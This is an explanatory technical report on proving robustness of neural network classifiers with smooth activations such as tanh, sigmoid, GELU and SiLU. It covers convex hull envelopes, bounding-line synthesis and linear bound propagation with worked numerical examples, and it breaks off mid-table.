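# Tight and scalable convex relaxations for certifying neural networks with non-ReLU activations

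## What does certifying a neural network mean, and why does the activation function matter?

Certifying a neural network means proving what the trained network will do on every input in some region, including untested ones. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. If a classifier labels a photograph "panda", a certificate is a proof that it gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of that photograph.

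Researchers certify neural networks because noise too faint for a person to see can change the label a network gives an image. In the best-known example, the noise changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon". The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. Defences tested only against known attacks have a poor record. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes an arms race in which new attacks soon defeat each new defence. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the altered input stays inside the certified region.

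### The certification problem

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. If z is the vector of values leaving one layer, the next layer computes

y = Wz + b, and then z′ = σ(y),

where W holds the weights, b the constants and σ the activation function. The last layer leaves out σ and gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Without σ the whole chain would collapse into a single linear map, and anyone could write down its smallest value over a box of inputs in one line. All the difficulty of certification comes from σ.

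The region is usually a ball around one test image x₀, containing every x within a distance ε of x₀, where ε is the perturbation radius. This report mostly measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1/255 lets every value change by up to one brightness step. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that this is the smallest radius they had seen in the literature on image datasets.

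Certifying x₀ is then a minimisation. For each wrong class c, find

m(c) = the minimum, over all x in the region, of (score of the correct class − score of class c).

If m(c) is positive for every wrong class c, no input in the region can change the network's answer, so the image is certified. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 such margins.

The margin is not a convex function of the input and can have many local minima. An attack searches for a negative margin by descending locally, so it may stop at a minimum that is not the lowest. If it reaches a negative margin, it has found a real counterexample, but failing to find one proves nothing, because the margin may be lower elsewhere. A proof requires a positive lower bound on the true minimum.

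### Bounding the margin from below

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get such a number. It gives each neuron pre-activation bounds, an interval [l, u] that provably contains the neuron's input y for every x in the region. Suppose the values z entering a layer lie between the vectors l and u. Write W⁺ for the positive entries of W and W⁻ for the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

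W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ Wz + b ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

If σ never decreases, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval for the next layer. The method takes four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much computation as running the network, so it works on networks of any size.

A toy network shows the weakness. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs two scores, tanh(x + 1) for the correct class and tanh(x) for the wrong one. Since tanh is increasing, the correct class always wins, and the smallest margin is about 0.20, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first score below by 0 and the second above by 0.76, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.76. This bound combines the first score's minimum, at x = −1, with the second score's maximum, at x = 1, although no single input produces both.

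A convex relaxation keeps some of the connection. It replaces the equation z = σ(y) at each neuron with a convex set that contains every true pair (y, z) and possibly others. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and minimising a linear function over such a set is tractable. In the toy network, tanh(y) stays above the line 0.48y for y between 0 and 2, and tanh(x) stays below the line 0.82x + 0.06 for x between −1 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.48(x + 1) − 0.82x − 0.06 = 0.42 − 0.34x, which never falls below 0.08 in the region. This bound is positive, so it certifies the region, which the interval bounds failed to do.

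For any relaxation, the relaxed set contains every input-output pair that the real network can produce, so the minimum over this set is at most the true minimum. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the point that attains it may not correspond to any real input. The bound of −0.76 above, for example, is negative even though the network satisfies the property. A bound's tightness is how close it comes to the true minimum.

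Errors also compound across layers, because a verifier builds each neuron's relaxation from that neuron's pre-activation bounds, which it computes from the relaxations of earlier layers. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), tighter pre-activation bounds leave fewer robust inputs uncertified. The error of relaxations that treat each neuron separately can grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021).

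### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. This report uses "certificate" only for results from methods that are sound in theory, though Li and colleagues point out that rounding errors in computer arithmetic have made some verifiers unsound in practice. The annual verification competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

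A method is complete if it also decides every instance correctly, given enough time. If a complete method finishes without a certificate, a counterexample exists. Relaxations alone are sound but incomplete, so they leave some inputs neither certified nor refuted, because the bound is too loose and no attack succeeds.

Deciding a case can take a long time. One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from running α,β-CROWN, that year's winning verifier, on six networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, 2,994 of 60,000 cases remained undecided.

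### Why ReLU is the easy case

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at 0. If a neuron's pre-activation bounds lie on one side of 0, the function is a straight line between them and needs no relaxation. If the bounds straddle 0, as −1 and 1 do, the smallest convex set containing the graph is a triangle, in this case with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Splitting the interval once, at 0, makes the description exact, because each half of the graph is a straight segment.

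A verifier that makes this cut at every straddling neuron gets a finite, though possibly exponentially long, list of linear problems that it can solve exactly. Most complete methods depend on this.

Tanh, by contrast, cannot be cut into straight pieces. Its graph over [−1, 1] is a shallow S, and cutting it at 0 leaves two arcs. The arc over [0, 1] rises above the straight line between its endpoints by up to 0.08. A second cut, at 0.5, reduces the largest gap there to about 0.02. Further cuts shrink the gap but never eliminate it.

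The functions in common use differ in how they bend:

| Function | Definition | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, y) | Two straight pieces that meet at 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−y)) | S-shaped: convex up to 0, concave after it |
| tanh | (e^y − e^(−y))/(e^y + e^(−y)) | S-shaped |
| arctan | arctan(y) | S-shaped |
| GELU | y·Φ(y), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | Convex between −1.41 and 1.41, concave outside; lowest value −0.17, near y = −0.75 |
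| SiLU (Swish) | y·sigmoid(y) | Convex between about −2.4 and 2.4, concave outside; lowest value −0.28, near y = −1.28 |
| Mish | y·tanh(ln(1 + e^y)) | Convex in the middle, concave at both ends; lowest value −0.31, near y = −1.19 |

The last three resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner and are harder to bound than the S-shaped functions. They have two inflection points, so whether a bounding line is valid depends on where the interval lies relative to both. They also fall before they rise, so even interval arithmetic requires checking whether the lowest point lies inside the interval. The next section gives the tightest convex set for each shape.

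There is evidence that curved activation functions make exact verification harder in principle. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm can decide every verification question about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU if and only if an algorithm can decide the first-order theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still listed the question as unresolved in April 2026. Exact verification of ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

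The difference in worst-case complexity mostly disappears if a small error is acceptable. Isac and colleagues note that computing a network's largest or smallest output up to a fixed tolerance is NP-complete for smooth activations too, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) places a robust variant of verification in the same class for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and Swish. The practical gap between ReLU and smooth activations is therefore probably due less to worst-case complexity than to the shape of the functions, since verification tools exploit linear pieces, which smooth activations lack.

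### Which networks use which function

Many standard image networks, including VGG-16 and the ResNets, use ReLU. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process sequences, use sigmoid and tanh. More recent designs use smoother alternatives to ReLU. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) lists GELU in GPT, BERT and the Vision Transformer, and Swish or a variant of it in the LLaMA language models and the object detectors YOLOv4 and YOLOv7. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) notes that many modern networks with gated layers use SiLU instead of GELU.

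Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces the GELU in GPT-2 with LeakyReLU, which has two straight pieces, so that a solver can check the network, and finds almost no drop in language modelling performance. This approach requires retraining, so it doesn't help certify a model already in use.

### The open problem

The question for the rest of this report is whether any method can handle networks with any of the usual activation functions and certify a useful share of ImageNet images at a useful radius with a practical amount of computation. ImageNet is the standard large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 input values per image.

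Whether a certification method is useful and fast enough is a matter of judgement, but the literature offers some yardsticks. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that a method proves both correct and robust. It cannot exceed the attack upper bound, which is the fraction of images on which an attack finds no counterexample. The smallest radius reported is about 1/255. Li and colleagues treat a day of computing time per image as the limit of feasibility, while several image benchmarks in the 2026 competition allow 100 seconds.

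The problem makes three separate demands, and existing methods tend to meet one or two of them.

*Generality* means that the method works with any activation function, without weeks of expert work on each new one. Kern and colleagues report that existing optimisable relaxations, whose bounding lines a verifier can tune, still rely on hand-made constructions for each function.

*Tightness* means that the bound is positive on most inputs that are robust. Interval arithmetic is general and needs little enough computation to use on ImageNet, but its bounds on networks of that size are "trivial", according to the survey.

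The time and memory needed for certification also depend on the activation function. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) used the bounding library auto_LiRPA on GELU and ReLU networks and found that the GELU relaxations required significantly more computation.

Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. The open problem therefore concerns the networks people train in practice, where good heuristics may still succeed.

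Several groups have described the problem as open. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called certification beyond ReLU "largely unexplored" and offered a first general method, CROWN. In 2021, Müller and colleagues came closest to stating the full problem when they wrote that a precise and scalable verifier for different activation functions and realistic architectures "remains an open and difficult challenge". Li and colleagues identify the trade-off between tightness and scale as the main obstacle. Among the methods they compared, they found none for general networks that gave useful bounds at ImageNet size.

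Statements of the open problem from 2026 are narrower or broader than this. Kern and colleagues say the remaining challenge is to extend optimisable relaxations to general activations. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification as a whole an open problem, even for ReLU networks. The only ImageNet-sized network in their competition is a VGG-16, which uses ReLU. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) presents a new method that handles only ReLU networks and leaves general activations to future work.

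## What is the tightest convex relaxation of a single activation function?

The tightest convex relaxation of an activation function is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex set that contains every point (y, σ(y)) with y between l and u. Every other convex relaxation contains the hull, so a method that treats each neuron separately cannot use a tighter one.

Two curves bound the hull. The lower envelope is the highest convex function that stays below σ on [l, u], and the upper envelope is the lowest concave function that stays above it. A pair (y, z) belongs to the hull exactly when y lies in [l, u] and

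lower envelope at y ≤ z ≤ upper envelope at y.

If σ is convex, the lower envelope is σ itself, and the upper envelope is the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph. ReLU is convex, so for l < 0 < u its hull is the triangle of the previous section, which takes three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Softplus, ln(1 + e^y), is a smooth convex approximation of ReLU. Its upper envelope is again a chord, but its lower envelope is a curve. Each tangent to the curve gives one valid linear inequality, and the exact hull needs all of them. A linear program can use only finitely many, so some gap remains. Tanh on [0, 1] also has this problem, but it is concave there, so its tangents bound it from above. Tangents at 0 and 1 leave a gap of up to 0.06, and adding a third at 0.5 reduces the maximum gap to 0.023.

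### The envelopes of an S-shaped function

Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are convex up to 0 and concave after it. On an interval to one side of 0, the envelopes are again the function and its chord. On an interval that straddles 0, the upper envelope usually starts as a straight line from the left end of the graph to a point d on the concave side, where the line is tangent to the curve, and then follows the curve to u. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, call this shape "secant-then-function".

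At d the line and the curve must have the same slope, because a line that crossed the curve would leave part of it above the line. This gives the tangent-point equation:

σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l), with d ≥ 0.

For tanh and sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues solve it by binary search. To see why that works, write

h(d) = σ′(d)(d − l) − (σ(d) − σ(l)).

h is positive at d = 0 because σ is steeper at 0 than anywhere between l and 0. Its derivative, σ″(d)(d − l), is negative for d > 0, so h decreases and crosses zero only once. If the search stops slightly to the right of the crossing, the tangent there passes above the left end of the graph and is still a valid upper line.

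If the crossing lies beyond u, the upper envelope on [l, u] is the chord. A quick test is whether the curve's slope at u is at least the chord's slope.

The lower envelope mirrors the upper one. It follows the curve from l to a tangent point d ≤ 0, then runs straight to the right end of the graph. If the curve's slope at l is at least the chord's slope, the entire lower envelope is the chord.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the chord has slope 0.762 and the curve has slope 0.420 at 1, so the upper tangent point lies inside the interval. Solving the equation gives d ≈ 0.458, where the slope is about 0.816. The upper envelope is the line 0.816y + 0.055 from −1 to 0.458, and tanh itself from there to 1. This line, with its coefficients rounded, certified the toy network in the previous section. Since tanh(−y) = −tanh(y), the lower envelope is tanh from −1 to −0.458 and then the line 0.816y − 0.055.

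On [−0.5, 1.5] the lower envelope is instead the chord, 0.684y − 0.120. The curve's slope at −0.5 is 0.786, steeper than the chord's, and a tangent from the right end would touch the curve at about −0.632, outside the interval. The upper envelope still has a tangent point inside the interval, at 0.244, where the slope is 0.943.

The upper tangent point fell from 0.458 to 0.244 because l rose from −1 to −0.5. Carrasco and Muñoz prove that raising l never increases the tangent point, and that lowering u doesn't change it until u reaches that point. The upper tangent point therefore depends only on l, so a program can compute a table of tangent points in advance.

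### GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU are concave, then convex, then concave again. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, derived their envelopes for a library used in global optimisation, where a solver searches for the provably best input to a model that contains a neural network. The envelopes depend on which of the function's two inflection points lie inside [l, u]:

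| Inflection points inside [l, u] | Shape on the interval | Envelopes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Convex or concave | The function and its chord |
| Right one only | Convex, then concave | As for an S-shaped function |
| Left one only | Concave, then convex | As for an S-shaped function turned upside down |
| Both | Concave, convex, concave | Lower: line, curve, line. Upper: chord |

In the last case, the lower envelope has two tangent points. A line from the left end of the graph touches the curve between the left inflection point and the function's minimum, and a line from the right end touches it between the minimum and the right inflection point. Between the two tangent points, the envelope is the function itself.

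The upper envelope is a chord even though the function is concave near both ends. To the left of the first inflection point, the function falls while the chord rises, so the function lies below the chord. To the right of the second, the function has a slope above 1 and the chord has a slope below 1, so the function stays below the chord until they meet at the right endpoint.

For GELU on [−3, 3], the upper envelope is the chord 0.5y + 1.496. The lower envelope is a line of slope −0.08 from −3 to about −0.98, follows GELU to 0.98, and is then a line of slope 1.08 up to 3. The tangent points are symmetric about zero because GELU, like SiLU, is y/2 plus an even function.

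GELU's hull has an area of 5.06 on this interval, compared with 4.5 for ReLU's triangle. On [−1, 1], GELU's hull is smaller, at 0.44 compared with 0.5. Judged by hull area, GELU is harder to relax than ReLU only on the wider interval. On both intervals, ReLU has the advantage that three lines describe its hull exactly.

### One line above and one below

The fastest verifiers use one line above the function and one below instead of the whole hull, because a single pair of lines takes little compute to pass through a network, as the next section explains. This relaxation is looser than the hull even for ReLU. On [−1, 1], the hull is a triangle with area 0.5, while the best pair of lines encloses an area of 1.

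For S-shaped functions, CROWN (Zhang et al.) takes its bounding lines from the envelopes. If the interval straddles 0, it extends the straight part of each envelope across the whole interval. If the interval lies on one side of 0, it uses the chord as one bound and a tangent as the other. Any tangent point in the interval gives a valid bound, and CROWN does not specify which to use.

DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, doesn't search for a tangent point. On a straddling interval it gives both lines the same slope, the smaller of σ′(l) and σ′(u). The lower line passes through the left end of the graph and the upper line through the right end. These lines are valid because an S-shaped function is least steep at one of the two ends, so it rises at least as fast as the lines between them. But they can be much looser than CROWN's.

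The usual way to compare such lines is by area: the best pair encloses the least area over [l, u]. A short calculation turns this into a rule. For an upper line ay + b, the area between the line and the function is

(u − l)(am + b) − (the integral of σ from l to u), where m = (l + u)/2.

The integral does not depend on the line, so minimising the area means minimising the line's height at the midpoint m. No valid upper line can pass below the upper envelope at m, and some valid line always touches it there. *SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) proves the general result that an upper line has the least area exactly when it touches the upper envelope at the midpoint. For functions of several inputs, the region's centre of mass replaces the midpoint.

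For ReLU, this gives the rule that Zhang and colleagues use for the lower line. The best lower line is z = y when u is larger than |l|, because the midpoint is then positive, and z = 0 when u is smaller.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the midpoint is 0, which lies on the straight part of both envelopes, so CROWN's lines already have the least area. On [−0.5, 1.5] the midpoint is 0.5, to the right of the upper tangent point at 0.244. The least-area upper line is therefore the tangent at 0.5, which has slope 0.786, while CROWN's line has slope 0.943. The areas compare as follows:

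| Relaxation of tanh | Area on [−1, 1] | Area on [−0.5, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Least-area lines | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| CROWN's lines | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| DeepPoly's lines | 1.37 | 2.01 |
| Interval bounds | 3.05 | 2.73 |

Kern and colleagues prove that an upper line is looser than necessary if its slope lies outside the range of slopes found on the upper envelope, because another valid line is then tighter at every interior point of the interval. The same holds for lower lines and the lower envelope. On [−0.5, 1.5], the lower envelope of tanh is a chord with slope 0.684, so that is the only slope worth using for a lower line. DeepPoly's lower line has slope 0.18 and is about 1.0 below the curve at y = 1.5, where the chord meets the curve.

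Least area is only a proxy for a tight final bound. Paulsen and Wang (2022) point out in *LinSyn* that the ideal criterion would be the precision of the whole analysis, but this depends on every neuron at once and is impractical to compute. The least-area pair of lines may therefore not be the best for a given property, so later methods tune the lines.

### Lines for functions without a hand-made rule

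The rules so far depend on knowing where a function bends. For a new activation function, someone has to work this out and prove that the resulting lines are valid. Several methods automate this, most of them by finding a line that is nearly valid and then shifting it far enough to make it valid.

Paulsen and Wang's method, LinSyn, needs only the function's definition. It samples the function at evenly spaced points and solves a small linear program to find the line with the least area under it that stays above all the samples. The function may still rise above this line between samples.

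For example, suppose we sample tanh on [−0.5, 1.5] at four evenly spaced points. The linear program returns the line through the middle two samples, 0.776y + 0.036. Between those samples tanh rises almost 0.039 above the line, so we must raise the line by 0.039 to make it a valid upper bound. Its height at the midpoint of the interval is then 0.462, which matches the least-area tangent to three decimals. Even four samples can give a good slope, but we still have to prove that the shift is large enough.

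LinSyn estimates the shift with a local optimiser and adds a small safety margin. dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, then searches for a point where the shifted line is not a valid bound. It divides the interval into pieces and uses interval arithmetic to rule out such a point in each. If dReal cannot rule one out, LinSyn shifts the line by another 0.000001 and repeats the check. This typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines, but a network may need thousands of pairs for each image.

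SOL (Biktairov and Deshmukh) replaces the solver with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the function changes by at most L per unit of input. SOL divides the interval into cells and samples the function at the centre of each. The line's slope is also at most L, so the gap between line and function changes by at most 2Lr between the centre of a cell and its edge, where r is half the cell's width. If the gap at the centre is at least 2Lr, the line is valid on the whole cell. If not, SOL can raise the line by the shortfall to make it valid.

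This would be slow with equal cells. Tanh has L = 1, so guaranteeing a shift of at most 0.001 on an interval of length 2 would take 2,000 cells. SOL starts with a few wide cells and splits only those that would force a large shift, which are mostly near the points where the line touches the curve. The line and the curve have almost the same slope near those points, and a second test based on the slopes allows wider cells there. SOL stops when the area is guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance of the minimum, whereas LinSyn gives no such guarantee.

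A second method by Paulsen and Wang, example-guided synthesis, does most of its computation before verification. It generates examples of good bounding lines for many intervals and uses machine learning to fit a function that maps an interval to a pair of lines. These lines are not guaranteed to be valid bounds, so the method bounds their largest violation by rigorous global optimisation and shifts them by that amount. At run time the verifier only has to evaluate the function. According to Kern and colleagues, the method works only within ranges fixed beforehand and may fall back on less precise bounds outside them.

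Kern and colleagues reverse the order of the steps. They choose any slope a and compute the offset that makes the line valid:

b(a) = the maximum of σ(y) − ay over y in [l, u].

For some functions, finding the maximum takes only a few evaluations. For tanh and a slope a between 0 and 1, the maximum is at l, at u, or at one of the two points where tanh has slope a, which are ±artanh(√(1 − a)). For functions such as Mish, which have no such formula, the method first encloses the function between two verified piecewise linear functions and then maximises over the segments. It builds this enclosure once, and every slope tried afterwards gives a sound line with little extra computation. LinSyn and SOL would have to repeat their soundness procedures for each new slope.

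### Why relaxing a formula piece by piece is looser

Another general approach, which needs no synthesis, is to bound a function by combining bounds on its simpler parts. For example, SiLU is y times sigmoid(y), so a program that can bound sigmoids and products can also bound SiLU. The auto_LiRPA library can handle unfamiliar functions this way. The resulting bounds are valid but can be very loose, as Paulsen and Wang show for SiLU on [−1.5, 5.5].

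Write s for sigmoid(y). On this interval s is at least 0.18, and auto_LiRPA bounds it above by the line 0.22y + 0.51. Since y + 1.5 and s − 0.18 are both non-negative, so is their product, which gives

ys ≥ 0.18y − 1.5s + 0.27.

Replacing s with its upper line gives the lower bound −0.15y − 0.495. At y = 5.5 this bound is −1.32, while SiLU is 5.48. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so the constant bound −0.28 is tighter than this line on almost the whole interval.

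The main source of error is the product ys. Its inequality holds for every y from −1.5 to 5.5 and every s from 0.18 to 1, including pairs such as y = 5.5 and s = 0.18. No input produces that pair, because s is close to 1 when y is large. Treating y and s as separate variables ignores this connection, just as interval arithmetic ignored the one between the two scores of the toy network. The line used for s adds more error because it reaches 1.72 at the right end, while a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

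Relaxing SiLU as a whole avoids both errors. Only its right inflection point lies in the interval, so the rules for S-shaped functions apply. The least-area lower line is then about 1.06y − 0.37. The upper line hardly changes, because the composed upper line is already close to the chord. The composed pair encloses about four times as much area as the least-area pair.

Wilhelm and colleagues found the same effect for softplus, sigmoid, GELU and others when they combined elementary relaxations by the standard rules. They also note that the tightness of the relaxation depends on how one writes the formula. The bipolar sigmoid, (1 − e^(−y))/(1 + e^(−y)), equals tanh(y/2). The second form gives a tighter relaxation because y occurs only once, but not every activation function has such a form.

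Bounding the factors of a product separately loses little tightness when they depend on different variables. For example, an LSTM multiplies the sigmoid of one quantity by the tanh of another, and Paulsen and Wang found that bounding this product as a whole gained little.

The exact envelopes usually take longer to compute, mainly because of the search for tangent points. On [−3, 3], Wilhelm and colleagues measured 1.41 microseconds for SiLU's envelopes against 0.19 for the composed relaxation, and 249 against 135 for GELU. They judged the extra time small compared with the rest of a global optimiser's work, and tighter relaxations leave the optimiser fewer subproblems to solve.

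## How do linear bounds pass through a network?

Linear bound propagation combines the lines that bound each activation into a single linear function of the network's input that never exceeds the margin. A simple formula gives this function's minimum over a box, so most of the work is in building the function. The method builds it one layer at a time, working backwards from the output.

Several groups independently found versions of this method, which goes by names such as CROWN, DeepPoly and backsubstitution. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that these verifiers all bound the same relaxed problem and differ mainly in the lines they choose.

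### From the output back to the input

The margin between two classes is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Its coefficients are the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix, so the bounds start from an exact expression.

Suppose the method has worked back to a layer with y = Wz + b and z′ = σ(y), and has established that

margin ≥ a·z′ + d

for every input in the region. The vector a holds one coefficient per neuron, and d is a constant. Each neuron i has a lower and an upper line that are valid between its pre-activation bounds:

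sᵢyᵢ + tᵢ ≤ z′ᵢ ≤ Sᵢyᵢ + Tᵢ.

If aᵢ is positive, the term aᵢz′ᵢ is smallest when z′ᵢ is smallest, so the method replaces z′ᵢ with its lower line. If aᵢ is negative, a large z′ᵢ makes the term small, so the method uses the upper line. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the positive and negative parts of a, defined as for W earlier. With products taken entry by entry, the new coefficients are

g = a⁺s + a⁻S,

and the bound becomes

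margin ≥ g·y + d + a⁺·t + a⁻·T.

Substituting y = Wz + b then gives a bound in terms of the previous layer's values:

margin ≥ (gW)·z + (g·b + d + a⁺·t + a⁻·T).

This has the same form as the bound at the start of the step, with gW in place of a, so the method can repeat the step until the bound depends only on the input x. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the step in essentially this form. The step is sound because replacing an activation by a line can only lower the right-hand side, and substituting y = Wz + b leaves it unchanged.

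At the input, the bound reads margin ≥ a·x + d. If every input value may change by at most ε, the worst case moves each one by ε against the sign of its coefficient. The final bound is therefore

a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + d,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For a region measured by Euclidean distance, the Euclidean length of a takes the place of ‖a‖₁.

### A worked example

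Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two scores, tanh(x + 0.5) for the correct class and tanh(x) for the wrong one. The margin is

tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x).

It is always positive because tanh is increasing, and its true minimum is about 0.144, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first:

tanh(−0.5) − tanh(1) ≈ −0.462 − 0.762 ≈ −1.22.

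Linear bound propagation proceeds as follows.

1. The two neurons have inputs y₁ = x + 0.5 and y₂ = x, so their pre-activation bounds are [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1].
2. The margin is z′₁ − z′₂, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. The first neuron needs a lower line and the second an upper line.
3. The lower line for tanh on [−0.5, 1.5] is the chord, 0.6836y₁ − 0.1203. The upper line on [−1, 1] is the tangent through the left end of the graph, 0.8162y₂ + 0.0546.
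4. The margin is therefore at least 0.6836y₁ − 0.8162y₂ − 0.1749.
5. Substituting y₁ = x + 0.5 and y₂ = x gives −0.1326x + 0.1669.
6. With x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, the minimum is 0.1669 − 0.1326 ≈ 0.034.

The bound is positive, so it proves the property.

The improvement over intervals comes entirely from step 5, where most of the two x terms cancel. If we minimised the first line and maximised the second separately, the result would be −0.462 − 0.871 ≈ −1.33, which is worse than interval arithmetic. The lines bound each neuron's range more loosely than the intervals do, but unlike intervals, they show how each neuron changes with x. Both scores rise with x, so much of the change cancels when we subtract one from the other.

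For the same reason, a verifier should bound the difference between two scores directly instead of bounding each score and subtracting. Zhang and colleagues mention this as an improvement to their basic procedure.

The lines still don't capture the curved part of the dependency. At x = −1, both lines touch their curves, so the bound is exact. At x = 1, the chord touches its curve again, but the tangent is 0.109 above tanh, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.034 and 0.144.

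### Pre-activation bounds and the cost of depth

In the example, the pre-activation bounds came directly from the input. In a deeper network, the verifier has to compute them for every hidden layer before it can draw any lines there. It treats each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and runs the same procedure twice, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. It can bound the first layer's pre-activations without any lines. Those bounds determine the lines for the first activations, which the verifier uses to bound the second layer, and so on.

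The final bound depends heavily on how tight these bounds are. If a cruder method had given the two neurons in the example intervals twice as wide, [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2, 2], the lines would have to be valid over them. The final bound would then fall from 0.034 to about −0.29, even though x still lies between −1 and 1.

The recursion also explains the cost. Consider a network with L layers of n neurons each. To bound all the neurons in layer k, the verifier carries an n-by-n matrix of coefficients back through k − 1 layers, with one matrix multiplication per layer. The total number of multiplications is

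1 + 2 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2,

which is 15 for 6 layers and 66 for 12. Doubling the depth thus roughly quadruples the work. Each multiplication takes about n³ operations, so Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(L²n³). Running the network on one image takes only about Ln² operations.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the same computation as one backward pass for every neuron that needs a bound. Each backward pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. A large network can have millions of such neurons, and the coefficient matrices also take up memory.

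A faster variant computes the hidden layers' bounds by interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only for the final margins. With 1,000 classes, it needs 999 backward passes, regardless of the number of hidden neurons. The intervals are wider, so the lines are looser. Xu and colleagues recommend this variant for training networks to be certifiable, which requires recomputing the bounds at every step.

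A verifier can also skip some computation in ReLU networks, because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps the interval bounds for such neurons and runs backward passes only for the rest. Tanh and GELU are not linear on any interval, so every neuron whose input can vary needs a linear relaxation, which tighter bounds on that input can improve.

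There is no direct formula for the largest radius that a verifier can certify, because the pre-activation bounds and the lines both change with ε. Zhang and colleagues use binary search and recompute every layer's bounds for each value of ε they try, which multiplies the computation again.

### When a linear program gives the same answer

A general solver can also use the lines. The unknowns are the input and all the neurons' values. The constraints are the equations y = Wz + b, the input region, the pre-activation bounds, and one lower and one upper line per neuron. If the input region is a box, minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program.

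A solver considers all constraints at once, so one might expect a better bound than from a single backward pass. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, proved that the two bounds are equal under three conditions:

- each neuron has exactly one lower and one upper line;
- the linear program and the backward pass use the same lines;
- each method uses the same lines for a neuron every time it bounds something in a later layer.

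When a neuron has one lower and one upper line, its value can be anywhere between them. The minimum is reached on the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and on the upper line if it is negative. The backward pass makes the same choice. Starting from the worst input and following the chosen lines forward through the network gives a point that satisfies every constraint and attains the bound.

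The third condition, which Lyu and colleagues call self-consistency, ensures that the pre-activation bounds are redundant in the linear program, because every point that satisfies the line constraints also satisfies bounds computed from the same lines. Bounds computed from other lines can exclude some of these points, and the solver may then find a higher minimum. Lyu and colleagues observed different results when the condition failed.

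In the example, a linear program with the same two lines would also return 0.034. A tighter bound requires different lines or more constraints per neuron. Using the full convex hull of each tanh raises the minimum to about 0.094, at x ≈ 0.64, because the upper envelope follows the curve there. A backward pass reaches the same value if its upper line for the second neuron is the tangent to tanh at x ≈ 0.64. That tangent has the same slope as the first neuron's chord, so the x terms cancel.

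### What CROWN showed in 2018

Before Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN, fast methods of this kind relied on ReLU's two straight pieces. Fast-Lin, the closest predecessor, also required a neuron's upper and lower bounding lines to have the same slope. CROWN removed both restrictions. On larger ReLU networks, choosing the lower line's slope freely increased the average certified radius by 19 to 26%.

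They then trained fully connected networks with other activations on two standard image collections: MNIST, which has small grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The average certified radii, measured by the largest change to any pixel, were:

| Network | ReLU | tanh | Sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
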